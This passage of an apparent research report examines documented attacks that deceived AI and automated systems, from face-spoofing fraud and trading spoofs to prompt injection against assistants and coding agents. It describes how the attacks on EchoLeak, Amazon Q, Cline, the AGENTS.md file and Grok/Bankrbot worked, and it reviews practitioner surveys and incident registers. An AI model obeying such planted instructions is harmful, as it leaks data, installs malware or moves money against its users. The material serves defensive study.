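Web scans find planted text but seldom find a system that acted on it. Incident reports start with a known target, so they can show what an attack did to a working system and what losses it caused. The cases range from crimes that led to convictions to tests by security companies. In the table, "crime" means that a court convicted someone, and "apparent crime" means that the facts suggest a crime but no conviction is known.

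| Case | System deceived | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | A chatbot that learned from Twitter users | Organised trolling; poisoning is an unproven claim |
| Shanghai invoices, from 2018 | Face recognition on a tax platform | Crime |
| Changsha payments, reported in 2026 | Face checks on payment accounts | Crime |
| Business jet near Baghdad, 2023 | Satellite navigation and an autopilot | Interference by an unknown party |
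| Navinder Sarao, 2010 | Traders and programs that read an exchange's order book | Crime; causing the 2010 crash is an unproven claim |
| Peraire-Bueno brothers, 2023 | Cryptocurrency trading bots | Acquittal |
| Simon Weckert, 2020 | Google Maps | Artwork |
| EchoLeak, 2025; Bunq and Manus, 2026 | AI assistants | Research demonstrations |
| Amazon Q, 2025 | A coding agent | Intrusion that the intruder called a protest |
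| Cline, 2026 | An agent that sorted bug reports | Intrusion; motive unproven |
| Planted AGENTS.md file, 2026 | A coding agent | Apparent crime, stopped in time |
| Grok and Bankrbot, 2026 | A chatbot and a payment bot | Apparent crime |

### A chatbot, two face checks and an autopilot

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from its conversations on Twitter. Users sent it many racist and sexist messages, and it began to post similar ones. Microsoft took it offline within a day and apologised. The company said a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability, which it did not describe.

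Researchers often cite Tay as an early case of poisoning, but some of its offensive posts simply repeated sentences at users' request, which is no evidence that the model had learned anything. Other offensive posts answered ordinary questions, which fits poisoning better. The attack is well documented because the posts were public, but without a technical account from Microsoft, outsiders cannot tell how it worked or how far users had changed Tay's later behaviour.

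Two fraudsters in Shanghai, surnamed Wu and Zhou, deceived the face recognition system that a government-run tax platform used to verify its users, according to prosecutors cited in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. They bought high-definition photographs and personal data on a black market and used them to pass the identity check. Their shell company could then issue fake tax invoices to clients.

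Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* describes how two hackers animated photographs so that the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. Still photographs would probably not have passed the biometric check. According to the case's entry in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, as copied on the website PromptRiskDB, the hackers then used a virtual camera app. Such an app presents a prepared video to other software as if it came from the camera.

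The system wrongly accepted the video as a live person in front of the camera. The face in the video was the victim's, and the model may have matched it correctly, so the case probably was not an adversarial example in the narrow sense, although the vulnerability database AVID files it under that term.

The crime is well attested, but the best-known figure for its proceeds, $77 million, is not well supported. Prosecutors valued the fake invoices at 500 million yuan, about $76 million. The ATLAS entry reports that the pair "collected" $77 million, and Biometric Update also treats the sum as their gain. But the pair earned what clients paid for the invoices, not the value printed on them. If clients had paid 1% of that value, for example, the pair would have made 5 million yuan. SHINE's *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou* apparently concerns the same case, since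 the district and the sum match. It reports jail sentences for two people and fines of up to 70,000 yuan.

A court in Changsha sentenced a student to one year and ten months in prison for a smaller fraud of the same type. According to Asia Business Daily's *Stole 10 Million Won with a Single Photo*, he turned stolen photographs into AI-generated videos and used them with authentication codes to reset victims' payment passwords. In both cases, the fraudsters needed personal data or codes as well as a convincing face.

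False satellite navigation data has misdirected a real aircraft. In September 2023, OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight planners, published a report from the crew of a business jet flying from Europe to Dubai. Near Baghdad, the jet lost its GPS position. Its backup, an inertial system that tracks position from the aircraft's own movements, also failed. The crew noticed the problem when the autopilot began turning the jet left and right. They asked air traffic controllers for headings, and the jet nearly entered Iranian airspace without permission.

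Other crews reported similar failures in the area that month, and the US aviation regulator issued a safety alert about GPS jamming and spoofing in January 2024. Nobody has publicly identified who sent the signals. They may have come from military equipment aimed at drones rather than at the jet.

### Trading programs and a false traffic jam

Many trading programs read an exchange's order book, the list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Anyone who can place an order can therefore feed data to other people's programs. Spoofing means creating a false impression of supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel.

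Navinder Sarao, a British trader who worked from his parents' house in London, deceived other traders and their programs in the market for futures on the S&P 500, an index of US shares. He used a modified trading program that placed large sell orders slightly above the current price and moved them whenever the price moved, so hardly anyone could accept them. Other traders and their programs mistook the orders for real supply, which pushed the price down, and Sarao traded on the movement. In 2016, he pleaded guilty in a US court to spoofing and wire fraud and agreed to give up about $12.9 million in gains. In 2020, a judge sentenced him to the time he had already served and a year of home detention.

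The guilty plea is strong evidence of the deception, but nobody has proved that Sarao caused the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. US regulators alleged that his orders put nearly $200 million of selling pressure on the market for more than two hours and contributed to the crash. But the regulators' own report of September 2010 had traced the start of the crash to a mutual fund's automated sale of futures worth about $4.1 billion, and did not mention him. He had also cancelled his orders minutes before the steepest fall, and he used the same technique on many other days without causing a crash. He may still have made the market more fragile.

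#### Bait for trading bots

The brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno set a trap for trading programs on Ethereum, a public ledger of cryptocurrency transactions. New transactions wait in a public queue until a participant called a validator adds them to the ledger in a batch called a block. "Sandwich" bots search the queue for large purchases, buy the same token just before one goes through, and sell just after it has raised the price.

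BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* and UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case* (2026), which relays a CoinDesk report, describe how the trap worked in April 2023:

1. The brothers placed eight bait purchases in the queue when their own validator was about to add the next block. Several bots prepared trades around them.
2. An intermediary called a relay held the block that contained these trades. Normally it shows a validator the contents only after the validator has signed a commitment to publish the block unchanged.
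3. The brothers' validator signed a commitment with two important fields set to zero, so the network could not accept that block. The relay did not check the fields and released the contents.
4. The brothers then built a block of their own. They kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with large sales of the same tokens.

The bots bought tokens from the brothers at high prices and were left with almost worthless holdings, losing about $25 million in 12 seconds. The network fined the brothers' validator about one ether, roughly $2,000 at the time. The fine was less than a ten-thousandth of the gain, too small to deter this kind of attack.

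US prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and related offences. Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reports that jurors in the first trial deliberated for three days without reaching a verdict. On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both men.

The law firm Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) explains her reasoning. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that matters to the person who receives it, and the prosecution had not proved one. The bait purchases did not promise the bots anything. The prosecution also had not shown that a validator's signature was a promise to publish a valid block, rather than a commitment to either publish one or pay the penalty. And because the relay never checked the two fields, their contents had not influenced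 its actions.

Clarke distinguished the case from ordinary spoofing, which occurs on regulated markets whose rules forbid orders that traders intend to cancel. Ethereum had no comparable terms of use binding the brothers. Protos' *Code is Law* notes that Clarke did not rule on whether their conduct was moral, or whether it broke laws they were not charged under.

How the attack worked is therefore well documented, and the court ruled only on how the law classifies it. For the bots' owners it was a logic attack, because the brothers exploited the bots' trading rule and an unchecked step in the relay. Clarke relied on a 2025 decision in which another judge set aside Avraham Eisenberg's wire-fraud conviction for the same reason. Eisenberg had manipulated the trading platform Mango Markets in 2022 and withdrawn more than $100 million. A list drawn only from fraud convictions would omit both cases,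 although together they cost more than most of the other incidents combined.

#### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

In February 2020, the Berlin artist Simon Weckert published a video of an art project in which he pulls a small cart with 99 second-hand phones through nearly empty streets. Google Maps estimates traffic from the movement of phones, and in the video the streets on its map turn from green to red, the colour for a traffic jam.

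Weckert did not have to falsify any data, because every phone could report its true position and speed. He exploited the service's assumption that many slow phones mean many slow vehicles. Google responded without disputing the result. The evidence is the artist's own video, which does not show whether the false jam led any drivers to change route.

### Assistants deceived without known victims

Many of the best-known cases involving language-model assistants are demonstrations. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's e-mail and files. An attacker could send an employee an e-mail with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could retrieve the e-mail, follow the instructions and put confidential information into the web address of an image. The employee's browser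 would then try to load the image, which would send the information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

Microsoft confirmed the flaw, rated it critical, fixed it on its own servers and reported no affected customers. The lack of victims is less certain than the flaw itself, because a successful attack would have looked like an ordinary question and answer to the person using Copilot.

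The security company Blue41 found a similar weakness in the assistant of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test in which the attacker sent a customer €0.02 and wrote the injection in the payment's description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could deliver a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app. The test was a proof of concept, not an attack on a real customer, and Blue41, which sells protection for agents, published it as an example of its work.

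A third demonstration defeated a warning system. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports on a test of Manus, an agent that can read a user's Gmail. Manus recognised an ordinary hidden instruction and warned the user. Researchers at Salt Labs then used an obscure way of writing program code, and Manus ran the code while trying to decode it, giving a warning only afterwards. Salt Labs used harmless code and reported the flaw, which the developer has since fixed.

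OpenAI's test on an office vending machine belongs with these cases. All four attacks worked on real products, but the people who chose the targets were looking for weaknesses, so the cases don't show how often criminals had tried the same thing.

### Tampering with coding tools

Attacks on coding agents have more often involved live attack code, perhaps because these agents can run commands on a developer's computer. In July 2025, an intruder used an access token with excessive permissions to add text to Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant extension for a popular code editor. The text instructed the assistant's agent to delete files from the user's computer and resources from their cloud account. Amazon unknowingly distributed the text in an official update to the extension, which developers had installed nearly a million times.

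Amazon said in its security notice that the code failed to run because of a syntax error and changed nothing in customers' systems. The intruder told 404 Media that the code was never meant to work and that the aim was to expose poor security. Nobody has confirmed this motive, and the error would have stopped the code whether the intruder made it deliberately or by mistake.

#### A bug report that led to a release

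The attack on Cline, an open-source coding assistant, began with text that anyone could submit. The company's account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), mostly agrees with *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), written by the researcher who found the flaw.

In December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up an agent to sort bug reports on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The agent, based on Claude, could run commands. The program that started it copied each report's title directly into the agent's instructions. An attacker could therefore write a title that made the agent install the attacker's code.

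The agent had no permission to publish anything, but it shared a cache, a store of files kept for reuse, with the program that published Cline's nightly test version. Code that the deceived agent had installed could replace files in the cache. When the publishing program later loaded those files, it would expose the tokens that authorised new releases.

In Khan's tests on a copy of the project, Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted code every time, although he does not give the number of attempts. In the red-team competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, only 0.5% of attacks on the same model succeeded. The attacker had an easier task in Cline's system, because most of the competition's scenarios also required hiding the harm. Cline's system also placed the hostile text inside the agent's own instructions, rather than in a document that the model was trained to treat as untrusted, and installing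 a tool looked like part of the agent's task.

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times, but received no substantive answer until he published his findings on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent within half an hour. Someone had probably used the flaw by then. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) recovered a deleted bug report from 28 January whose title matched text from Khan's tests. Khan had run these tests on a public copy of the project, where the attacker could have found the method.

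Cline then tried to cancel the exposed tokens but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate agent that users had not asked for. The version was available for about eight hours, and The Hacker News (2026) cites a count of roughly 4,000 downloads. Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline found no other change to the program and no theft of user data. An outside researcher rated the overall impact as low because OpenClaw was not malicious and the installation did not start its background service.

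The harm was therefore minor, but the same token could have distributed real malware. Bargury concludes with high confidence that the attacker was a bug hunter, someone who looks for flaws for rewards, because the same account had tested a project that invited such attempts. He did much of the investigation with an AI tool. Neither Cline nor Khan has identified the attacker. The link between the bug report and the stolen token is also an inference, but a strong one, because suspicious failures appeared in the publishing program within days of the report.

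#### The instruction file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026, the company Forever Security described an attack it had interrupted on a customer's computer. A coding agent was trying to install function-color, a malicious package that had gone unnoticed for about two years, because of an instruction in a file named AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder (Help Net Security, *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, 2026). Developers use AGENTS.md files to guide coding agents on a project, so an agent working in the folder may follow the text as if its user had written it.

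The file resembled a long, ordinary set of engineering guidelines and was aimed at OpenAI's agent Codex. Nobody knew how it had arrived. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the researchers assume the browser saved it from a compromised website, which can happen without a click. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* adds that the news site Bleeping Computer checked a demonstration of this step with a harmless file. The demonstration shows that a file can arrive this way, but it doesn't establish how this one did.

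Forever Security reproduced the attack in its own tests:

| Test | Reported success |
|---|---|
| Codex changed its settings and ran the installed program | More than 90% |
| Claude Code redirected its traffic to the researchers' server | About 50% |
| Claude Code ran the researchers' code within the same session | About 20% |

The researchers wrote a different file for Claude Code, so the rows do not compare the two products under the same attack. The redirected traffic contained the user's login token, which was enough to take over the account. Most of the Codex tests used a harmless program in place of the malicious package. The reports do not give the number of attempts.

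These rates also assume that the file is already in the folder and the user starts an agent there. Codex follows such a file only in a trusted folder, and Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked in it. About half of Forever Security's customers run a coding agent in Downloads at least sometimes. The number of people with a hostile file there is unknown, and the company has reported one case.

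Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to fix, because an agent that follows its instruction file is working as designed. But a developer could require a person's approval whenever an agent changes its own settings, as Claude Code normally does. This safeguard would not depend on the agent recognising a hostile file, although a user in a hurry might approve the change anyway. Forever Security sells software that monitors agents, and the case helps it sell that product. Its report has some independent support, because others had documented the malicious package and npm, the public library that hosted it, had removed it.

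### A payment order in Morse code

In May 2026, an attacker used one automated system to get money from another. Grok, xAI's chatbot, publicly replies to users on the social network X. Bankrbot, a payment bot from a different developer, makes cryptocurrency transfers that users request in their posts. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and Grok's account had one.

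CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the attack from posts on X. A membership token in the wallet had apparently given the wallet broader transfer permissions. The attacker then posted a message in Morse code. Grok translated it into English in a public reply, which addressed Bankrbot and contained a request to send tokens. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens, worth between $155,000 and $200,000.

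Translating a message is ordinary work for a chatbot, so Grok may not have done anything that its developer would normally want to prevent. The failure came when Bankrbot took text from an account as proof that the account's owner wanted to pay. An earlier version of Bankrbot ignored all replies from Grok to prevent this kind of attack, but according to its developer, a new version lacked that safeguard. A limit on the amount or a list of approved recipients could also have stopped the transfer.

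The developer said 80% of the funds had come back and the remaining 20% was still under discussion. Some reports describe the retained tokens as an informal reward for finding the flaw, and none mentions a criminal charge, although the attack looks like theft.

The transfer is easy to verify because it is on a public ledger. How the attacker caused it is less certain, because the original post has disappeared and CryptoSlate could not examine it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) describes nearly every step as "reported" or "alleged" and relies on two articles. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) states the same sequence as fact, but its text is AI-generated, so it adds little independent evidence.

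### Common features and the missing rate

The known attackers mostly used inputs that the system was built to accept, such as a chat message, a face video, a sell order, a bug report or a bank transfer. None is known to have computed an adversarial example from a model's parameters. Similarly, the phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues examined used cropped and blurred logos. Computed attacks may still have occurred, because people are less likely to report changes they cannot see.

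In several cases, the first mistake mattered because it gave the attacker access to a more powerful later step. The tax platform let anyone who passed face verification issue invoices, and Bankrbot spent money in response to a public reply. Cline's publishing program loaded files that a much less trusted agent could replace. The operators could have limited these later steps without improving any model's ability to recognise deception.

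Nobody can calculate a success rate from such cases, however many there are. Suppose attackers make A attempts, a share p of them succeed, and a share d of the successes become public. The number of published successes is then

N = A × p × d

Published incidents alone don't show how often attacks succeed. Ten published successes could come from 1,000 attempts with a 10% success rate, if one success in ten became public, or from a million attempts with a 0.1% success rate, if one in a hundred did. Even the number of published incidents depends on whether demonstrations, stopped attacks and acquittals are counted.

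The share of attacks that becomes public probably also varies by type. Offensive posts and missing tokens are visible to everyone, while a false invoice or a stolen file may look like normal business. The amount of coverage also does not indicate the amount of harm. The AI Incident Database lists 28 reports about Tay, which mainly embarrassed Microsoft, and two about the attack on Grok and Bankrbot. Several entries can also repeat the same error. For example, both AVID and the PromptRiskDB copy of ATLAS wrongly give the $77 million in the Shanghai case as money collected.

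## Surveys of practitioners and registers of incidents

A company that notices an attack but doesn't disclose it leaves no public record. Anonymous surveys can uncover some of these attacks, because the people who build and run a system can describe what happened without naming their employer. Incident registers contain many more cases, but nearly all come from public sources.

### Which attacks organisations feared

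For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, a Microsoft team (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and none were start-ups. Most worked in fields such as cybersecurity, health care and government.

The interviewers listed attacks and asked which would affect each organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, which Kumar and colleagues tentatively attribute to the fame of the chatbot Tay. Four chose backdoors and two chose adversarial examples. The other 13 answers concerned stolen information: copying a model (six), reconstructing its training data (four), or finding out whether a particular record was in that data (three). The published counts contain a small error, because they add up to 29 answers from 28 organisations.

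The question was about possible damage, not past attacks. One analyst said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic" and worried more about malware and targeted phishing. Only five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and most security engineers could not detect them, so many of these organisations could have been attacked without knowing it.

### Twenty-four reports and five attacks

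Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever experienced a circumvention of their AI systems. Twenty-four of them (17.3%) said yes. Their descriptions show how little that percentage reveals about attacks on models:

| What the participant described | Participants |
|---|---|
| An attack on machine learning | 5 |
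| A data breach | 6 |
| Another kind of computer attack, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Two of the five attacks were poisoning and three were evasion. In one of the poisoning attacks, workers who labelled training data for a partner company stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would replace them. One participant described an evasion attack in which job seekers flooded a recruitment system with applications to find out what worked. The other two evasion cases were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the participants who reported them doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. Between 2.2% (three people) and 3.6% (five) of participants therefore described a deliberate attack on machine learning.

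The true share could be higher, because some of the nine unclear answers may have concerned such attacks. Another case came up only when the researchers asked about a different threat. Users had tested which comments triggered a company's spam and abuse filters and shared the results with one another.

The researchers found participants through their own contacts, social media and direct messages in online communities for machine-learning practitioners. Nine people declined after seeing the questionnaire because they knew too little about the topic or considered it irrelevant, so the remaining sample may have had more experience of attacks than average. Another declined because of confidentiality, and people who decline for that reason could have the most to report. Even in a random sample of 139, five cases would be compatible with a true share of about 1.5% to 8%. The figure is also a share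 of practitioners, so it cannot be compared with an attack success rate.

Poisoning was again the most feared attack. To check how seriously people took the questions, Grosse and colleagues included an invented threat, training data that deletes the finished model. Participants rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still expressed high concern about it. Participants who knew about adversarial machine learning were more worried about the real attacks but not significantly more likely to have experienced one. High concern may therefore reflect what people have read rather than what has happened to them.

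More recent evidence of this kind is thin. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Security training was associated with greater concern about attacks and machine learning training was not, but 12 people are too few to establish a general pattern. Large companies now also mention these attacks in official documents. *Unmitigated?* (2026) collects such statements, including a filing with the US financial regulator in which Meta lists prompt injection among its risks, though a company can list a risk without having been attacked.

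### What outsiders can reach

Surveys are more reliable about how a system is set up, because practitioners know this first-hand. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what an outsider could see or change, and compared the answers with the assumptions in published attacks. They recruited participants between April and July 2023, again through contacts, social media and online communities.

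Only 4.1% of participants gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, as a white-box attack requires. The share rises to 34.6% for attacks that do not need access to the model. A black-box attacker also needs enough queries. The table compares the minimum number of queries that 11 published black-box attacks required with the number that practitioners allowed.

| Queries | Published attacks that needed this many | Systems that allowed this many |
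|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | 15.6% |
| No answer | – | 19.1% |

Most of the attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and hardly any system had a limit in that range. However, an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems that allow more. It would have enough queries on about 24% of the systems, the total for the last three groups that gave an answer. Reducing the requirement to 100 queries would add only five percentage points. An attack that needed just a few queries could reach up to another 15.5% of the systems, so Grosse and colleagues recommend that researchers study attacks that need fewer than 100.

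Papers on poisoning attacks often assume even more access. Of the 16 such papers in an earlier review, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more. Among the practitioners, 71.6% said that outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said the data was publicly accessible.

"No access" can be misleading, however. At least 42% of the practitioners who gave that answer also took some of their training data from public sources, where an outsider might have planted something before they collected it. Nearly half of all participants (48.1%) adapted models that someone else had trained, which a hostile supplier could have tampered with. Still, if a company takes 30% of its data from the web, any single attacker would control far less than that. In the web-scale poisoning study, an attacker could buy control of about 0.01%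 of the data, so the newer experiments that use a few hundred documents are closer to what an outsider could do than those that alter a tenth of the data.

The survey is least informative about agents. The researchers did not recruit people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, and they finished before most companies had agents that read e-mail or web pages. An attacker who e-mails an agent needs no access to its training data or model, so a new survey would need questions about which outside texts the agent reads and which tools it can use after reading them.

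Grosse and colleagues also asked participants to rate from 1 to 100 how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers formed a bell curve around 50, and the researchers discarded them as uninformative. If practitioners cannot judge whether they would notice an attack, their reports of never having had one are weak evidence that none occurred.

### How the registers collect entries

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) compares nine collections of AI incidents and flaws. The sizes below come from a later version of the paper and are as of July 2026, although the count for MITRE ATLAS may be older.

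| Register | Entries | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | More than 16,600 | Media and research papers |
| Huntr | More than 2,300 | Flaws reported by registered users |
| AVID | More than 1,500 | Media and research papers |
| AI Incident Database | More than 1,500 | Media and research papers |
| Collection by Grosse and colleagues | 32 | Anonymous reports |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | 31 | Media and research papers |

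The AI Incident Database, modeled on aviation safety, lets anyone submit an incident, which editors review. Most of the material comes from news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). The OECD's monitor also includes hazards, which are events that could have led to harm.

The large registers also cover biased decisions, accidents and other failures without an attacker, so these totals do not show how many entries concern people who deliberately deceived an AI system. Counting only the malicious cases would still include deepfakes that people used to deceive other people. It could also leave out cases like the traffic jam that an artist staged for Google Maps, where nobody falsified any data.

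To calculate a share, researchers would have to read the entries and classify them by one definition. Bieringer and colleagues propose a reporting form that records the attacker's intent, the target, the defences in place and the harm. Three of them used it to label five incidents. Their agreement, measured as the number of labels they had in common divided by the number that any of them had used, averaged 0.71. When ChatGPT filled in the form, its agreement with the human coders was about 0.55, so an automated count of thousands of entries would be unreliable.

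### Why the counts mislead

A register can only include attacks that someone has noticed, so it favours attacks with visible results. Bieringer and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to use limited monitoring resources to catch the largest share of attacks on AI systems.

Companies that do notice an attack have reasons to say little about it. Early readers of the reporting form objected that it asked for information they would not want to share outside the company. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) covers only 32 incidents, even after combining published reports with newly collected ones. It also found that public accounts left out too much about the company and its system for outsiders to properly investigate the attackers' motives.

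Researchers' demonstrations, by contrast, raise the totals. MITRE ATLAS and AVID both draw on research papers, so a successful laboratory test can appear beside a crime such as the Shanghai tax fraud. Huntr lists flaws that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone has. One flaw can lead to many incidents, and one incident can involve several flaws, so adding the two together gives a meaningless total.

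Press attention affects both the number of recorded incidents and the number of reports on each. In March 2026, the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to figures quoted in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), so counting reports instead of incidents would give a total about four times as high. A rise in recorded incidents could mean more attacks or more coverage. If journalists covered 10% of successful attacks in one year and 20% in the next, the register would list twice as many even if the number of successful attacks had stayed the same.

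In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier research that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised software to attacks computed against a particular model. The surveys and incidents fit that view, although they may undercount computed attacks, which are harder to notice than stolen passwords.

### What reporting duties would add

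Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on the views of 23 experts, the article has applied since 2 August 2026, but later amendments postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and 2 August 2028 for the other. The article is unlikely to produce many reports until they do.

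Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report to the EU's AI Office. A code of practice gives more detailed instructions for these reports, including what to say about root causes.

Such duties could reveal cases that no journalist has heard of, described by people with access to the system's records. However, Article 73 requires providers to report serious harm, not every successful break-in or deception. EchoLeak, the flaw that could have exposed companies' files through Microsoft's Copilot, would not have required a report unless someone had suffered harm as the Act defines it. Providers also need not report failed attacks or harmless demonstrations, and they cannot report attacks that nobody has noticed. The reports would give a better count of serious harm, but not the number of attempts needed to calculate a success rate.

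Investigators also need records of what the system did. The Act requires operators to keep logs for at least six months, but does not specify that an agent's logs must include its tool calls, changes to its memory or tasks it hands to other agents. A false memory planted by an attacker may not take effect until more than six months later, when the log of how it got there may be gone. Pustozerova and colleagues want reports on agents to include these details, along with the source of every outside document and how much independence the agent had at each step. Logs this detailed would contain personal data and trade secrets, and a compromised agent might alter them.

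Even if authorities publish only totals to protect companies, the totals can reveal confidential information. If an authority announces four incidents of one type, a company that filed three of them learns that somebody else had the fourth. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a competitor could file reports to learn about others' incidents in this way, or that someone could attack a system just to force its owner to disclose confidential information. Fear of disclosure might also lead companies to report less. Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation, where the rules combine compulsory and voluntary reports, remove names and generally do not punish people for reporting honest mistakes. Similar voluntary reports could cover the failed attacks and near misses that Article 73 leaves out.
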